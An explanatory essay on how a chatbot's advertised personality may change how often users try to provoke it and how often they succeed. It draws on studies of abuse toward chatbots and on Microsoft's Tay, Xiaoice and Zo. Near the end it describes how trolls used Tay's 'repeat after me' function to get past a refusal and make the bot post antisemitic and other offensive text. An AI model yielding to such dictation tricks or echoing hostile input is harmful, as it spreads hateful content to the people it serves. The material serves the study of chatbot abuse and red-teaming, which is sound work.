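# How a chatbot's advertised personality affects what hostile users try to make it do

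## How advertising a chatbot's character could change attacks on it

Companies that release a chatbot usually advertise a personality for it. Many promise a warm companion or a careful assistant, while a few promise a rebel that will answer what its competitors refuse. Some users have tried to make chatbots produce obscene, hateful or dangerous text for as long as the public has had access to them. An edgy image could attract more of these attempts, and it could also change what goes wrong when they succeed.

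Microsoft introduced Tay, an English-language chatbot released in 2016, as an "AI that's got no chill", and marketed Xiaoice, its Chinese chatbot, as an "empathetic ear". Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, compare the two because both ran on the same underlying technology. Xiaoice gathered millions of monthly users, while Microsoft withdrew Tay after trolls (people who provoke others for fun) got it to make offensive remarks. The bots also served different countries in different languages, and Khadpe and colleagues concede that the descriptions cannot fully explain the different outcomes.

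### Terms

*Advertised character* means the personality a company claims for its system in launch posts, profile texts, advertisements and executives' remarks. Users can encounter these claims before they use the chatbot. A *persona specification* is the written instructions for the character the model should have. These may be in a training document or in a *system prompt*, which is text the operator gives the model before every conversation. The advertised character and the instructions can differ. For example, a company may advertise a chatbot as rebellious but instruct it to be diplomatic, or it may rewrite the instructions without updating the advertisement.

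A *provocation* is a user's deliberate attempt to get output that the user expects to be offensive, embarrassing or forbidden. A novelist who asks for a villain's speech is not provoking the chatbot. A customer who swears at a shop's chatbot over a late parcel is committing abuse, meaning hostility aimed at the bot, rather than provocation. Much of the older research counts abuse, which is easier to find in a log than intent, so its figures are only a rough guide to provocation.

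*Red-teaming* is attacking a system to find its failures, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its limits. Companies pay people to red-team, but many people do it without being asked. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter after ChatGPT's release, including software engineers, professors and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. The researchers describe the activity as "limit-seeking" and non-malicious, driven by curiosity and fun and to some degree by worry about harm.

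### Separating attempts from successes

A chatbot can fail often because many people attack it or because it gives way easily. A simple product keeps the two apart:

failures of a given kind = exchanges × attempt rate × success rate

The *attempt rate* is the share of exchanges in which a user tries that kind of provocation. The *success rate* is the share of those attempts that produce the output the user wanted.

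In an invented example, two bots each have 1,000,000 exchanges, and the second is advertised with an edgy slogan. Users try to provoke the first bot in 1% of exchanges and succeed in 2% of those attempts, which makes 10,000 attempts and 200 failures. They try to provoke the second in 3% of exchanges and succeed 10% of the time, which makes 30,000 attempts and 3,000 failures. The second bot fails 15 times as often because it faces 3 times as many attempts and each is 5 times as likely to succeed. If its maker dropped the slogan and attempts fell to 1% of exchanges, 1,000 failures would remain. If the maker kept the slogan but cut the success rate to 2%, 600 would remain.

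The same arithmetic applies to the *failure mix*, meaning how a system's failures divide among kinds such as slurs, sexual images or dangerous instructions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bot complies with 10% of requests for slurs and 1% of requests for dangerous instructions. If users make 5,000 requests of each kind, slurs make up 91% of its failures. If they instead make 1,000 requests for slurs and 9,000 for dangerous instructions, slurs make up 53%, even though the bot is unchanged.

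The formula leaves out failures that nobody sought, such as a slur in reply to an innocent question, which need a separate count. The two rates are also not independent. An image that attracts practised attackers can raise the success rate with no change to the model, and people tend to copy prompts that work. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) found 6,403 messages matching jailbreak patterns in 2023 traffic to 25 models, but only 2,199 distinct texts among them.

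Real data rarely give both rates cleanly. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close, with 142,808 conversations that users of five services had shared by public link. OpenAI's moderation tool, a program that flags toxic text, marked 4.0% of users' messages to xAI's Grok and 3.8% of those to Google's Gemini. The gap was much wider for replies, where the tool marked 6.3% of Grok's and 3.7% of Gemini's. We would expect this pattern if the difference came more from the systems than from their users. The measure is crude, though. A flagged reply may be exactly what the company permits, and people may share a chat because the reply was outrageous. A second detector, Detoxify, also rated Claude's replies more toxic than Grok's, though based on only 946 Claude conversations.

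### Four explanations

The *invitation explanation* starts from the fact that most users arrive without a plan and look for signs of what the chatbot is for. When a company advertises a bot as unfiltered, users learn that crude requests are welcome and will probably work, and they may also pick up ideas for what to ask. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which expectations formed before use influenced how people first treated a system, so the mechanism is at least plausible.

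According to the *challenge explanation*, a chatbot's careful image draws attacks, because a vulgar reply makes a better screenshot when it comes from a bot sold as safe than from one known to be vulgar. This fits the motives that Inie and colleagues recorded, since someone who seeks limits needs limits to find. It also fits how trolls treated Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft released after Tay. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, report that the ordinary troll hoped to embarrass the company by posting an inappropriate reply on social media. However, Inie and colleagues also note that public exposés appeared within hours of each major company's release of a new model, which suggests that novelty draws attackers whatever the chatbot's image.

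According to the *release explanation*, open permission reduces provocation by removing the thrill of breaking a rule. Refusals may also anger people, and a permissive bot refuses less often. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile user message roughly doubled after a refusal, controlling for conversation length and similar factors. This is weak support for the explanation, because refusals tend to follow requests that were already provocative, and models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies. The number of provocations can also fall because of how they are defined. A request is a provocation only if the user expects the output to be offensive, embarrassing or forbidden, so if a company openly allows swearing, some requests for it no longer count even though users type the same words.

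The *safeguards explanation* attributes differences in failures to training, filters and place of deployment, not to advertising. Its best argument is that large services always receive plenty of provocation. Even the quieter bot in the invented example faced 10,000 attempts, and the number of failures depended on how it handled them. Advertisements are written for customers, and the model may never process them. On this view, swapping the slogans of two systems and changing nothing else would not affect how often each one fails.

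The four lead to different expectations about the numbers:

| Explanation | Attempt rate | Success rate | Failure mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Higher for the edgy bot | No direct change | More of what the advertising hints at, such as slurs or crude jokes |
| Challenge | Higher for the careful bot, above all among practised attackers | May rise for the careful bot, because the attackers are more skilled | More output that clashes with the safe image, including dangerous instructions |
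| Release | Lower for the edgy bot, in whatever it openly allows | No direct change for what remains forbidden | Shifts toward what remains forbidden |
| Safeguards | About equal on the same platform | Depends on training and filters | Depends on where the filters have gaps |

More than one of these effects can occur at once. If edgy bots attract idle mischief and careful bots attract skilled attacks, both might draw more provocation than a bot with no particular image. A study comparing only the two extremes could then find no difference in the amount of provocation. The kinds of attempt would still differ, which is a reason to record them separately.

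### Different people, or the same people behaving differently

An edgy image may raise the attempt rate by attracting people who were going to provoke some chatbot anyway, or by leading ordinary users to try things they would not have tried elsewhere. The result is the same for the company, but the difference matters to everyone else because attracting provocateurs mostly moves provocation from one service to another, while changing ordinary users' behaviour adds to the total.

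In the largest relevant dataset, hostility toward a chatbot seems to depend heavily on who uses it. Zeng and colleagues examined 777,453 English conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged user messages for harassment or hate in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. To find out whether the models had provoked this, the researchers separated each user's opening message from messages that followed a reply. The flagged share ranged across models from 0.20% to 7.03% for opening messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for later ones. They conclude that most of the variation comes from which users each model attracts, and that base and "uncensored" models attract users who are hostile from the first message.

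That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the data support. The records have no user identifiers, so if one person opened politely with claude-1 and crudely with another model, the two conversations would seem to come from different kinds of users. Reputation can also affect users only when they know which model they are talking to. People on the site chose a model by name in some sessions and took part in anonymous contests in others, and the released data don't mark which sessions were which.

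The low figures for claude-1 do not refute the challenge explanation either, because the flags respond to toxic wording and a jailbreak often contains none. The researchers labelled a sample of messages that the harassment flags had caught but their own list of hostile phrases had missed. Only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant, and most of the rest asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes.

### Why slogans are hard to isolate

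Companies rarely change how they advertise a chatbot without changing other things too. A firm that wants to sell an edgy chatbot has reason to write an edgy persona specification and to loosen the training and filters that produce refusals, since customers would soon tire of a supposedly rebellious chatbot that refused every risky request. It also has reason to put the chatbot where people already argue. xAI, which advertised Grok's rebellious streak when it launched the chatbot in 2023, built it into the social network X. When the advertising, the looser limits and the platform arrive together, a high number of failures fits equally well with the advertising inviting more attacks and with weaker safeguards letting more of them succeed.

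The platform alone can affect every term in the formula. On a public network, a provocateur has an audience, successful prompts spread quickly, and bystanders join in. The platform also affects which failures become known, since anyone can see and count failures in public replies, while those in private chats may never be reported. Two bots that failed equally often could therefore have very different reputations. Causation may also run the other way, if a company picks an edgy image to suit the quarrelsome users it already has.

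Researchers can isolate the effect of a chatbot's description by randomly assigning people to see different descriptions of the same bot, so that the descriptions can't affect who uses it. They can also send identical prompts to models that are advertised differently, which measures how often attacks succeed but not how often users attempt them.

### How much abuse chatbots receive whatever their image

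Every chatbot receives some hostility, so any effect of advertising has to be measured against that baseline. In 2006 the journalist Tysome reported that 11% of conversations with the prize-winning chatbot Jabberwacky were pornographic, although its developer had programmed it to avoid sexual terms. The finding came from Antonella De Angeli, a lecturer at Manchester University.

In Brinkman and Grudin's summary, an often-repeated 2015 comparison found profanity in 80% of exchanges with Cleverbot, Jabberwacky's successor, and in 15% of instant-message exchanges between people. These figures probably overstate how much ruder people were to the chatbot. Conversations with Cleverbot ran longer, which gave profanity more chances to appear, and the program drew its replies from what earlier users had typed, so it could have sworn first. Profanity also includes much more than provocation.

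The highest abuse figure in circulation is for Mitsuku, later renamed Kuki, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, attribute a figure of 30% to its developer, Steve Worswick. Later sources differ on what this is a share of. New Statesman (2021) gave it as a share of conversations, while Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, wrote that 5 to 30% of user utterances are abusive. If one of a user's ten messages in a conversation is an insult, the whole conversation counts as abusive on the first measure, but only a tenth of the messages do on the second. The figure is best read as a developer's estimate from before 2020, and probably as an upper limit. Edgy marketing does not explain it, since Worswick, in *Designing an Ethical Chatbot*, described efforts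 to keep his products family friendly despite trolls. New Statesman suggested a link to racist and misogynistic stereotypes of young East Asian women, which would make the abuse an effect of the chatbot's character, though not of edginess.

Larger samples give lower figures. Cercas Curry and Rieser searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abusive keywords and found abuse, mostly sexual, in about 5%. Zeng and colleagues studied traffic from 2023, in which at least one of two detectors flagged about 5% of user messages. After they narrowed the count and corrected it for false alarms, mistreatment aimed at the assistant was 0.90%. They warn that people visit this kind of site to probe models, so neither of their figures describes everyday use.

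The kind of abuse varies with a chatbot's character even when the chatbot isn't advertised as edgy. Cercas Curry and colleagues compared Alana, a social bot with a female name and voice, with a carbon-offset assistant that had no marked gender and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s imitation of a psychotherapist. Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse, while the other two received more insults to their intelligence. The bots also differed in purpose, medium and period, so gender may not explain all of the difference in abuse.

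Deliberate provocation is harder to count because someone has to judge motive. Brinkman and Grudin had panels read the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users. Among users who did not lose interest at once, the panels judged the main motive to be trolling for 16% and non-sexual abuse for 4% (a table in the same paper gives 10.1% for abuse, which would push the total above 100%). The researchers balanced the sample across platforms and levels of use, so these percentages cannot be applied to all Zo users.

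They also observed that almost all users began by testing what the bot could do. This phase can pass quickly. The founder of Plum, a financial chatbot, told BBC News' *Britain’s ‘bullied’ chatbots fight back* that "nasty" messages fell from about 5% in a user's first week to 0.1% after the first month, though the company had meanwhile taught the bot to answer insults with jokes. Because a newly launched bot has only new users, comparing its first week with the settled traffic of an older rival would show a gap in attempts even if the two had the same image.

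## Experiments that change only how a chatbot is described

Khadpe and colleagues randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of a travel-booking bot that gave everyone the same service. One description likened the bot to a toddler and another to a shrewd executive. The descriptions changed how people rated the bot and how willing they were to cooperate with it, but the researchers found no difference in the kinds of words people used.

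### Warmth and competence

The researchers chose their descriptions using the *stereotype content model*, a social psychology theory that people judge others mainly on *warmth* (good nature and sincerity) and *competence* (intelligence, skill and responsibility). Someone can score high on one and low on the other. People form these judgements within about a tenth of a second, and the judgements affect how they feel and behave toward the other person.

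Khadpe and colleagues collected 50 ratings of each description from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, using 1-to-5 scales for warmth and competence. They then picked one description for each combination: "trained professional travel assistant" (warm and competent), "toddler" (only warm), "shrewd travel executive" (only competent), and "inexperienced teenager" (neither).

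Warmth varied moderately, from 3.62 for the professional to 2.22 for the executive, and none of the four descriptions suggested that the bot would be rude or rebellious. Edginess is also hard to place on these axes, because a bot advertised as mocking people may seem cold to some readers and warm to others who feel included in the joke. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether descriptions affect behaviour at all than of how an edgy description would affect it.

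Two older theories lead to opposite predictions about the ratings. According to assimilation theory, people tend to see what they expect, so a flattering description should improve their opinion of the bot. According to contrast theory, people notice the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a flattering description should disappoint them.

### The hidden operator and the travel task

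The researchers hired five customer-support workers to type the chatbot's replies while participants believed they were dealing with software, a method known as *Wizard of Oz*. This kept the quality of service high. Each participant read a randomly assigned description of the chatbot, and the operators did not know which one, so a quick or friendly operator could not systematically favour one description. The researchers told the operators to keep their replies emotionally neutral. The operators looked up hotels and flights in a fixed database, and if someone asked about anything else, they replied that they did not have the information.

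Each participant had to plan a solo holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, comparing the options and choosing a hotel package and outbound and return flights. The participants were American adults with an average age of 41 who received $4 for about 15 minutes. After the researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that a human was operating the chatbot, the main study had 140 participants, an average of 28 for each of the four descriptions and for a control group that read no description.

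### Effects on ratings and willingness to cooperate

The table gives average scores on 5-point scales from the main study. A dash means that the researchers found no effect of that axis.

| Measure | Low competence | High competence | Low warmth | High warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 | – | – |
| Expected warmth, before the chat | – | – | 2.71 | 3.53 |
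| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 | – | – |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 | – | – |
| Desire to cooperate with the bot | 4.39 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 4.23 |

The competence results fit contrast theory. People who expected a toddler or a teenager were pleased to get a capable assistant, while those who expected a professional were harder to impress. Warmth had the opposite effect, at least on cooperation, which was higher when the description was warmer. After the chat, though, people rated the bot about equally warm whichever description they had read (3.64 for the warm descriptions and 3.50 for the cold ones, not a significant difference).

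The cooperation score combined two questions about how likely the person would be to cooperate with the AI and to help it. It measures only what people said they would do, and a low score does not show that they wanted to provoke the AI. Someone willing to help a bot could also enjoy trying to make it swear.

In a follow-up with 120 people, the researchers compared five warm descriptions that differed in competence. Intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional, so most of the benefit came from very low expectations.

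Another 80 people read a description without chatting and rated their interest in trying the bot. Interest averaged 2.95 when the description presented the bot as competent and 1.5 when it did not. Warmth also raised interest (2.48 against 1.96). A company therefore has reason to advertise more competence than its users will later be happy with.

These last results also suggest that a description can affect who chooses to use a chatbot, which is one of the two ways an edgy image could raise the attempt rate. But an average can't show whether a description appeals to a particular minority. An edgy slogan could put most people off and still attract the few who want a chatbot to provoke.

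### Why the lack of a difference in wording is weak evidence

The descriptions did change how long the conversations were. Chats averaged 101 words when the description was warm and 82 when it was cold, and the warm group spent about four minutes longer with the bot. Khadpe and colleagues read the logs and noticed that the warm group tended to ask more questions and explore what the bot could do, for example by asking about checked luggage and hotel amenities. Longer chats like these would raise the number of exchanges in the formula for failures, but not necessarily the share that are provocations.

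The researchers compared what people said using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that sorts words into categories such as positive emotion, self-reference and cause. They found no significant differences between descriptions in how often participants and operators used each category. Taken at face value, this counts against the invitation explanation, because the descriptions changed people's opinions of the bot without detectably changing their language.

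However, the setting gave people very little opportunity to behave differently. A conversation about flights and hotel breakfasts has an obvious course, and participants had no incentive to stray from it, as the researchers point out. The researchers were surprised by the result and recommended that future work use open-ended conversations.

The participants also had no reason to provoke the bot. They were paid to complete a task and had no audience to amuse. The bot had no reputation to damage, so a screenshot of an offensive reply would have drawn little interest. The researchers discarded data from people who ignored the instructions or left the conversation midway. This is normal practice, but it could have removed any hostile users, since a participant who spent the chat trying to get the bot to say a slur would not have been following the instructions.

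The groups were also small. If 5% of people tried to provoke a plainly described bot and 15% tried to provoke one with an edgy description, groups of 28 would include one or two such people and about four, respectively, a difference that chance could easily hide. Word categories are also a poor way to find provocations, many of which contain no unusual words. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that language may have changed in ways the categories could not capture.

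### Rating the public descriptions of Tay and four other bots

The researchers then collected the public descriptions of five real chatbots, Tay, Xiaoice, Mitsuku, Replika (a companion app) and Woebot (a mental-health chatbot), and asked 50 people to rate them for warmth and competence in the same way as before. The raters judged all five competent, placing them between the recent graduate and the trained professional. Tay's description, which promised an AI with "zero chill", scored very low on warmth.

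Khadpe and colleagues note that Replika and Woebot seemed about as competent as Tay but much warmer, and that users treated them far better, which matches their experiment. Xiaoice, the "sympathetic ear", also stayed popular. The researchers suggest that Microsoft may have learned from this, since it gave Tay's successor, Zo, a warmer description. But trolls still made up a noticeable share of the Zo users that Brinkman and Grudin's panels examined.

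Mitsuku has the highest abuse figure of these bots, even though raters found its description warm. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to its exceptionally high advertised competence, since its developer promoted it as the world's best conversational chatbot. In their experiments, though, advertising high competence reduced willingness to cooperate only among people who had used the bot. Among those who had only read a description, it raised willingness to cooperate from 1.58 to 2.80. The explanation therefore works only if people abused Mitsuku because it had disappointed them, which the ratings cannot establish. With five bots and two axes, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits every case after the fact.

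Some raters may also have recognised Tay, because its description named Microsoft and its failure had been widely reported, and based their ratings on what they remembered.

The researchers caution that it is impossible to prove that the descriptions helped cause these bots' reception. That caution is less visible in a popular account by one of them, *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (Krishna, 2021). Krishna wrote that Tay "elicits low warmth and attracted a lot of antisocial users", which readers could easily take as cause and effect.

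### Telling people that a bot is caring or manipulative

A later experiment gives better evidence that a description can change how people talk to a bot. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University recruited 310 people to try a mental-health companion for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers split them at random into three groups. They told one group that the AI had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a bot using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and half to a version of ELIZA.

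People were much more willing to believe good things about the bot than bad ones. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed it, as did 79% of those told it was neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives a lower figure for the last group, with 24% perceiving the bot as malicious. The two figures may be based on different answers or different participants, but in both, most of the group rejected the description.

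People who thought the bot was caring also wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn, while the negative description had the opposite effect. The differences grew as the chats went on. A language model such as GPT-3 bases each reply on what the user has written, so a change in the user's tone can change the bot's tone, which then affects the user. Scientific American reported that the effect was absent with ELIZA, which follows fixed rules.

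This result makes it harder to separate attempts from successes. Advertising does not alter a model, but it can alter the replies if it changes what people type. A user put in a combative mood by an edgy slogan might get a more combative answer from the same system than a polite user would. The success rate could then rise along with the attempt rate, even though the company changed only the slogan.

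The experiment did not measure provocation, however. A chat can become more negative because the user is wary or curt, which is a reasonable way to treat a bot that supposedly intends to deceive. A warning about hidden motives also differs from an edgy advertisement, which tells users they will have fun. Some of the reported comparisons are between people who believed different things about the bot, not simply between the assigned groups. People who readily believe a bot is malicious may be more suspicious to begin with, and random assignment does not remove that difference.

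The description affected the conversations here but not in the travel experiment, most likely because talk about one's mental health is personal and open-ended, which gives users more ways to express what they think of the bot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also used a model that could respond to a change in tone, whereas the travel operators had instructions to stay neutral. If this is right, an advertised character should have a greater effect in a general-purpose chatbot than in one that books hotels.

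### Gender, race and humanlike behaviour

Other researchers have studied hostility more directly by counting abuse of bots and robots that differ in appearance or behavior, not in advertised character. Most of these studies are observational, but they show that people respond to cues about who a machine is supposed to be.

Brahnam and De Angeli (2012), in *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, analysed conversation logs from nine chatbots. Three male and three female characters had bodies on screen, one male and one female character had none, and the last appeared as a robot. They compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms and used it to search the logs. Users directed more sexual attention and swear words at the female characters and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. Gender affected the style of the conversations more than their topics.

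With so few characters, one or two unusual ones could have affected the result, and matching words against a dictionary doesn't show what the user wanted. Still, the finding agrees with Cercas Curry and colleagues' comparison, in which the bot with a female name and voice received more sexual harassment. In both cases, the character's apparent gender seems to affect the kind of abuse. This resembles what the invitation explanation predicts for the failure mix, except that these characters had no edgy message.

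Users also don't need much of a cue from the chatbot. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, reproduces an exchange in which someone repeatedly swore at Jabberwacky and turned the conversation into a long pornographic one. The bot had not been sexually provocative, and at one point it asked whether the user liked cake.

Race appears to have a similar effect to gender. In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) collected 535 YouTube comments on videos of three humanlike female robots and kept 328 after excluding comments such as duplicates and irrelevant remarks. Six assistants who did not know the hypotheses marked comments as dehumanising if they were objectifying, racist or abusive. The share marked as dehumanising was 42% for Bina48 (which resembles a Black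 woman), 36% for Yangyang (an Asian woman) and 18% for Nadine (a White woman).

The researchers also checked whether YouTube commenters were this hostile to everyone. For videos of three women (the singer Beyoncé Knowles, the actor Cameron Diaz and the model Liu Wen), the share of hostile comments ranged from 11% to 17%. The researchers acknowledge that celebrities may attract unusually friendly comments, so this comparison probably exaggerates the gap between robots and people. A bigger weakness is that only one robot in one video represented each race, and the robots and videos differed in other ways that could have affected the comments. The commenters were also writing about the robots, without hoping for a reply, so their comments were not provocation in the strict sense.

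Companies often advertise chatbots as having a humanlike personality, which may also affect abuse, although the evidence is mixed. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *What's to bullying a bot?*, examined 283 conversations with Cleverbot and found more verbal aggression and sexual comments where the bot seemed more humanlike. They warn that they cannot infer a cause because they did not manipulate anything. Abuse could make the bot seem more humanlike, because Cleverbot draws on what earlier users typed and may answer an insult with a retort that an annoyed person once wrote.

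In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) compared humanlike and non-humanlike service bots. In their first online experiment, 175 people used one of the two kinds of bot. Both worked without errors, and the researchers observed no increase in frustration or aggression. They then gave 201 people bots that made a series of mistakes. Frustration with the mistakes led to aggression, especially among impulsive users. Seeming human made the errors more frustrating, but it also made people more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. Frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words with the more humanlike bot.

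Together, the two papers give little reason to think that a humanlike character attracts abuse by itself. However, Cleverbot's users were chatting for entertainment, while the service bots' users wanted help. The experiments also concern anger at a bot that fails, and people who set out to provoke a bot may not be angry.

### Whether the same people are abusive elsewhere

Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, used Twitter to check whether people who abuse robots are also hostile in general. They selected 40 people who had tweeted at the robots Bina48 or Sophia, half of them abusively. They then read the 50 tweets each person had posted closest in time to that tweet, 2,000 in all.

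Abusive tweets made up 15% of the general tweets from people who had abused a robot, compared with 3% for the others. This suggests that many people who insult robots also insult other people, and it fits Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that hostility depends mainly on a model's users.

Because the study's tweets came from around the same time, the researchers could not tell whether users had a lasting antisocial personality or were temporarily in a bad mood. They also chose equal numbers of abusive and non-abusive users, so the sample does not show how common either type is. Even among users who had abused a robot, 85% of general tweets were not abusive, so the situation may also matter. The definition of abuse included sexist, racist, violent and generally offensive remarks, so people who test a chatbot's limits out of curiosity, like those Inie and colleagues interviewed, might not stand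 out on this measure.

### The missing experiment

A brief search of research preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned people to see an edgy description of a chatbot and counted how often they tried to provoke it. A few recent experiments are partly similar, but they change the chatbot's own language, not just what people are told about it.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes the experiment with the most relevant persona. Participants received film recommendations from a chatbot that, depending on their group, used aggressive, affiliative (friendly) or self-defeating humour, or was serious. There was also a control group. Aggressive humour is at least similar to what an edgy chatbot offers. But because the humour appeared in the replies, any hostility from users could be a reaction to what the bot had just said, so a design like this cannot isolate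 the effect of an advertisement.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) studied charitable donation, a decision with real consequences for someone else. They assigned each of 360 people to one of eight charity chatbots whose language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combined personality changed people's emotions and their opinions of the bot, but did not affect their donation decisions. Participants considered the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. As in the travel experiment, ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. Asking people whether an edgy bot seems unpleasant or fun would not reveal whether they would try to provoke it.

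A chatbot platform could run such a test with enough users. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment from December 2025 with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot platform. For eighteen days, 4,865 of them talked to a warm, empathetic persona and 4,721 to a concise, neutral one. The platform used different system prompts with the same underlying model, so it varied the persona specification but not the advertised character. Still, groups of this size are large enough to measure even rare behaviour. If 1% of users provoked one version and 2% provoked the other, there would be about 47 provocateurs in one group and 97 in the other, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

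A direct test would give new users the same bot, with the same system prompt and filters, but describe it to some as edgy, to others as careful, and to the rest in plain terms as a baseline. Users would chat about whatever they liked. Raters who did not know which description each user had seen would count the provocations and sort them by type.

Such a test would still measure only how a description changes the behaviour of people who have already signed up. To learn whom the description attracts, a company would have to show different advertisements to similar audiences and record who joined and what they tried to make the chatbot do. If the chats were private, the test would also miss the effects of a public audience.

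## Tay, Xiaoice and Zo: three Microsoft chatbots built on the same technology

Microsoft's Xiaoice became a celebrity in China, while Tay lasted about 16 hours in the United States. Tay's successor, Zo, ran for more than two years even though trolls attacked it throughout. The three are a natural comparison because they shared much of their technology and had different personalities, but Microsoft also changed a lot besides the personality each time.

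It is only approximately true that the three chatbots shared the same technology. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, write that Tay used the technology behind Xiaoice, and call the code "functionally similar". Brinkman and Grudin describe Xiaoice, Zo and two bots for Japan and India as siblings with a common base, but list Tay separately.

| | Xiaoice | Tay | Zo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | China | United States | United States |
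| Public life | From 2014 | About 16 hours in March 2016 | 2016 to 2019 |
| Advertised character | Empathetic teenager, sometimes sassy | Entertainer of about 19 with "zero chill" | Friendly woman in her early twenties, with some sass |
| Main platforms | Weibo and WeChat | Twitter, Kik and GroupMe | Kik at first, later Facebook Messenger, GroupMe and others |
| Known defences | State censorship of the platforms | Some filters and prepared answers | Over 100,000 trigger words and phrases, timeouts, live monitoring |
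| Outcome | Tens of millions of users | Withdrawn after offensive posts | Survived a six-day attack |

### How Microsoft presented Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. In the bot's Twitter profile, which Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s New AI Chatbot Speaks Like a Teen* reproduced, the company called it an "A.I. fam from the internet that's got zero chill!" ("Fam" is slang for a close friend, and someone with no chill does not hold back.) The profile continued: "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

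Microsoft was therefore advertising the bot as unrestrained and inviting users to help it learn. The invitation may have mattered as much to trolls as the slogan did, because telling them that the bot learned from whoever talked to it gave them an obvious way to try to make it say something vile.

Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom it described on Tay's website as the main users of mobile chat services (Snopes, 2016). Kati London, who led Tay's development, told BuzzFeed News that the bot was "really designed to be entertainment" and "definitely has positions on things". Improvisational comedians supplied some of its material. Tay could play games, tell jokes and comment on users' selfies.

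Journalists tested Tay's limits immediately. The BuzzFeed News reporter, who had tried Tay for a week before the launch, opened his article with Tay's answer to whether it would kill baby Hitler ("Of course"). Gizmodo's writer tried some "mild trolling" on the first day. Reporters test most new products this way, so the slogan may not have prompted them. Still, readers of the BuzzFeed News article learned that Tay would answer questions about Hitler.

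### The repeat function

Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog, reconstructed the day from tweets and posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks and offensive humour. The first thread about Tay on the site's politics board, /pol/, started at 11:00 and was titled "Tay - New AI from Microsoft". For almost six hours, people on the board tried to provoke the bot more or less at random. They found many of its replies funny but did not gain control of what it posted.

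At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that if someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever text came next. Five minutes later another person posted instructions and an example on /pol/.

If this timeline is right, the attempt rate was already high before lunch, and the success rate jumped in the late afternoon, after people had found a function that let them write Tay's posts themselves. The slogan was the same all day, so this is good evidence that safeguards explain the successes, but it doesn't explain why so many people were trying.

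BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes the same change within a single conversation. A user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, which replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then switched to the repeat game and got the remark. Many of the most notorious posts followed this pattern. People also sent in pictures of Hitler to misuse a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

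Some offensive replies did not depend on the repeat function. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was using it unprompted. The blogger initially believed something similar, but withdrew the claim after finding no case where Tay later reused text planted through the repeat function. He thought the Gervais reply looked more like a program clumsily joining phrases from a large body of text.

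He had no access to Tay's code, so he could not determine how much Tay learned that day. If it did learn, early provocations could have made later failures more likely, even in reply to innocent questions. Otherwise, most of the damage came from one carelessly designed feature.

Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. But a list of subjects to avoid offers little protection if users can dictate sentences about subjects that are not on it.

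Tay had posted roughly 95,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, by the time Microsoft took it offline. The published accounts do not say what share of those tweets were offensive or what share of the messages it received were provocations.

### Microsoft's account of a coordinated attack

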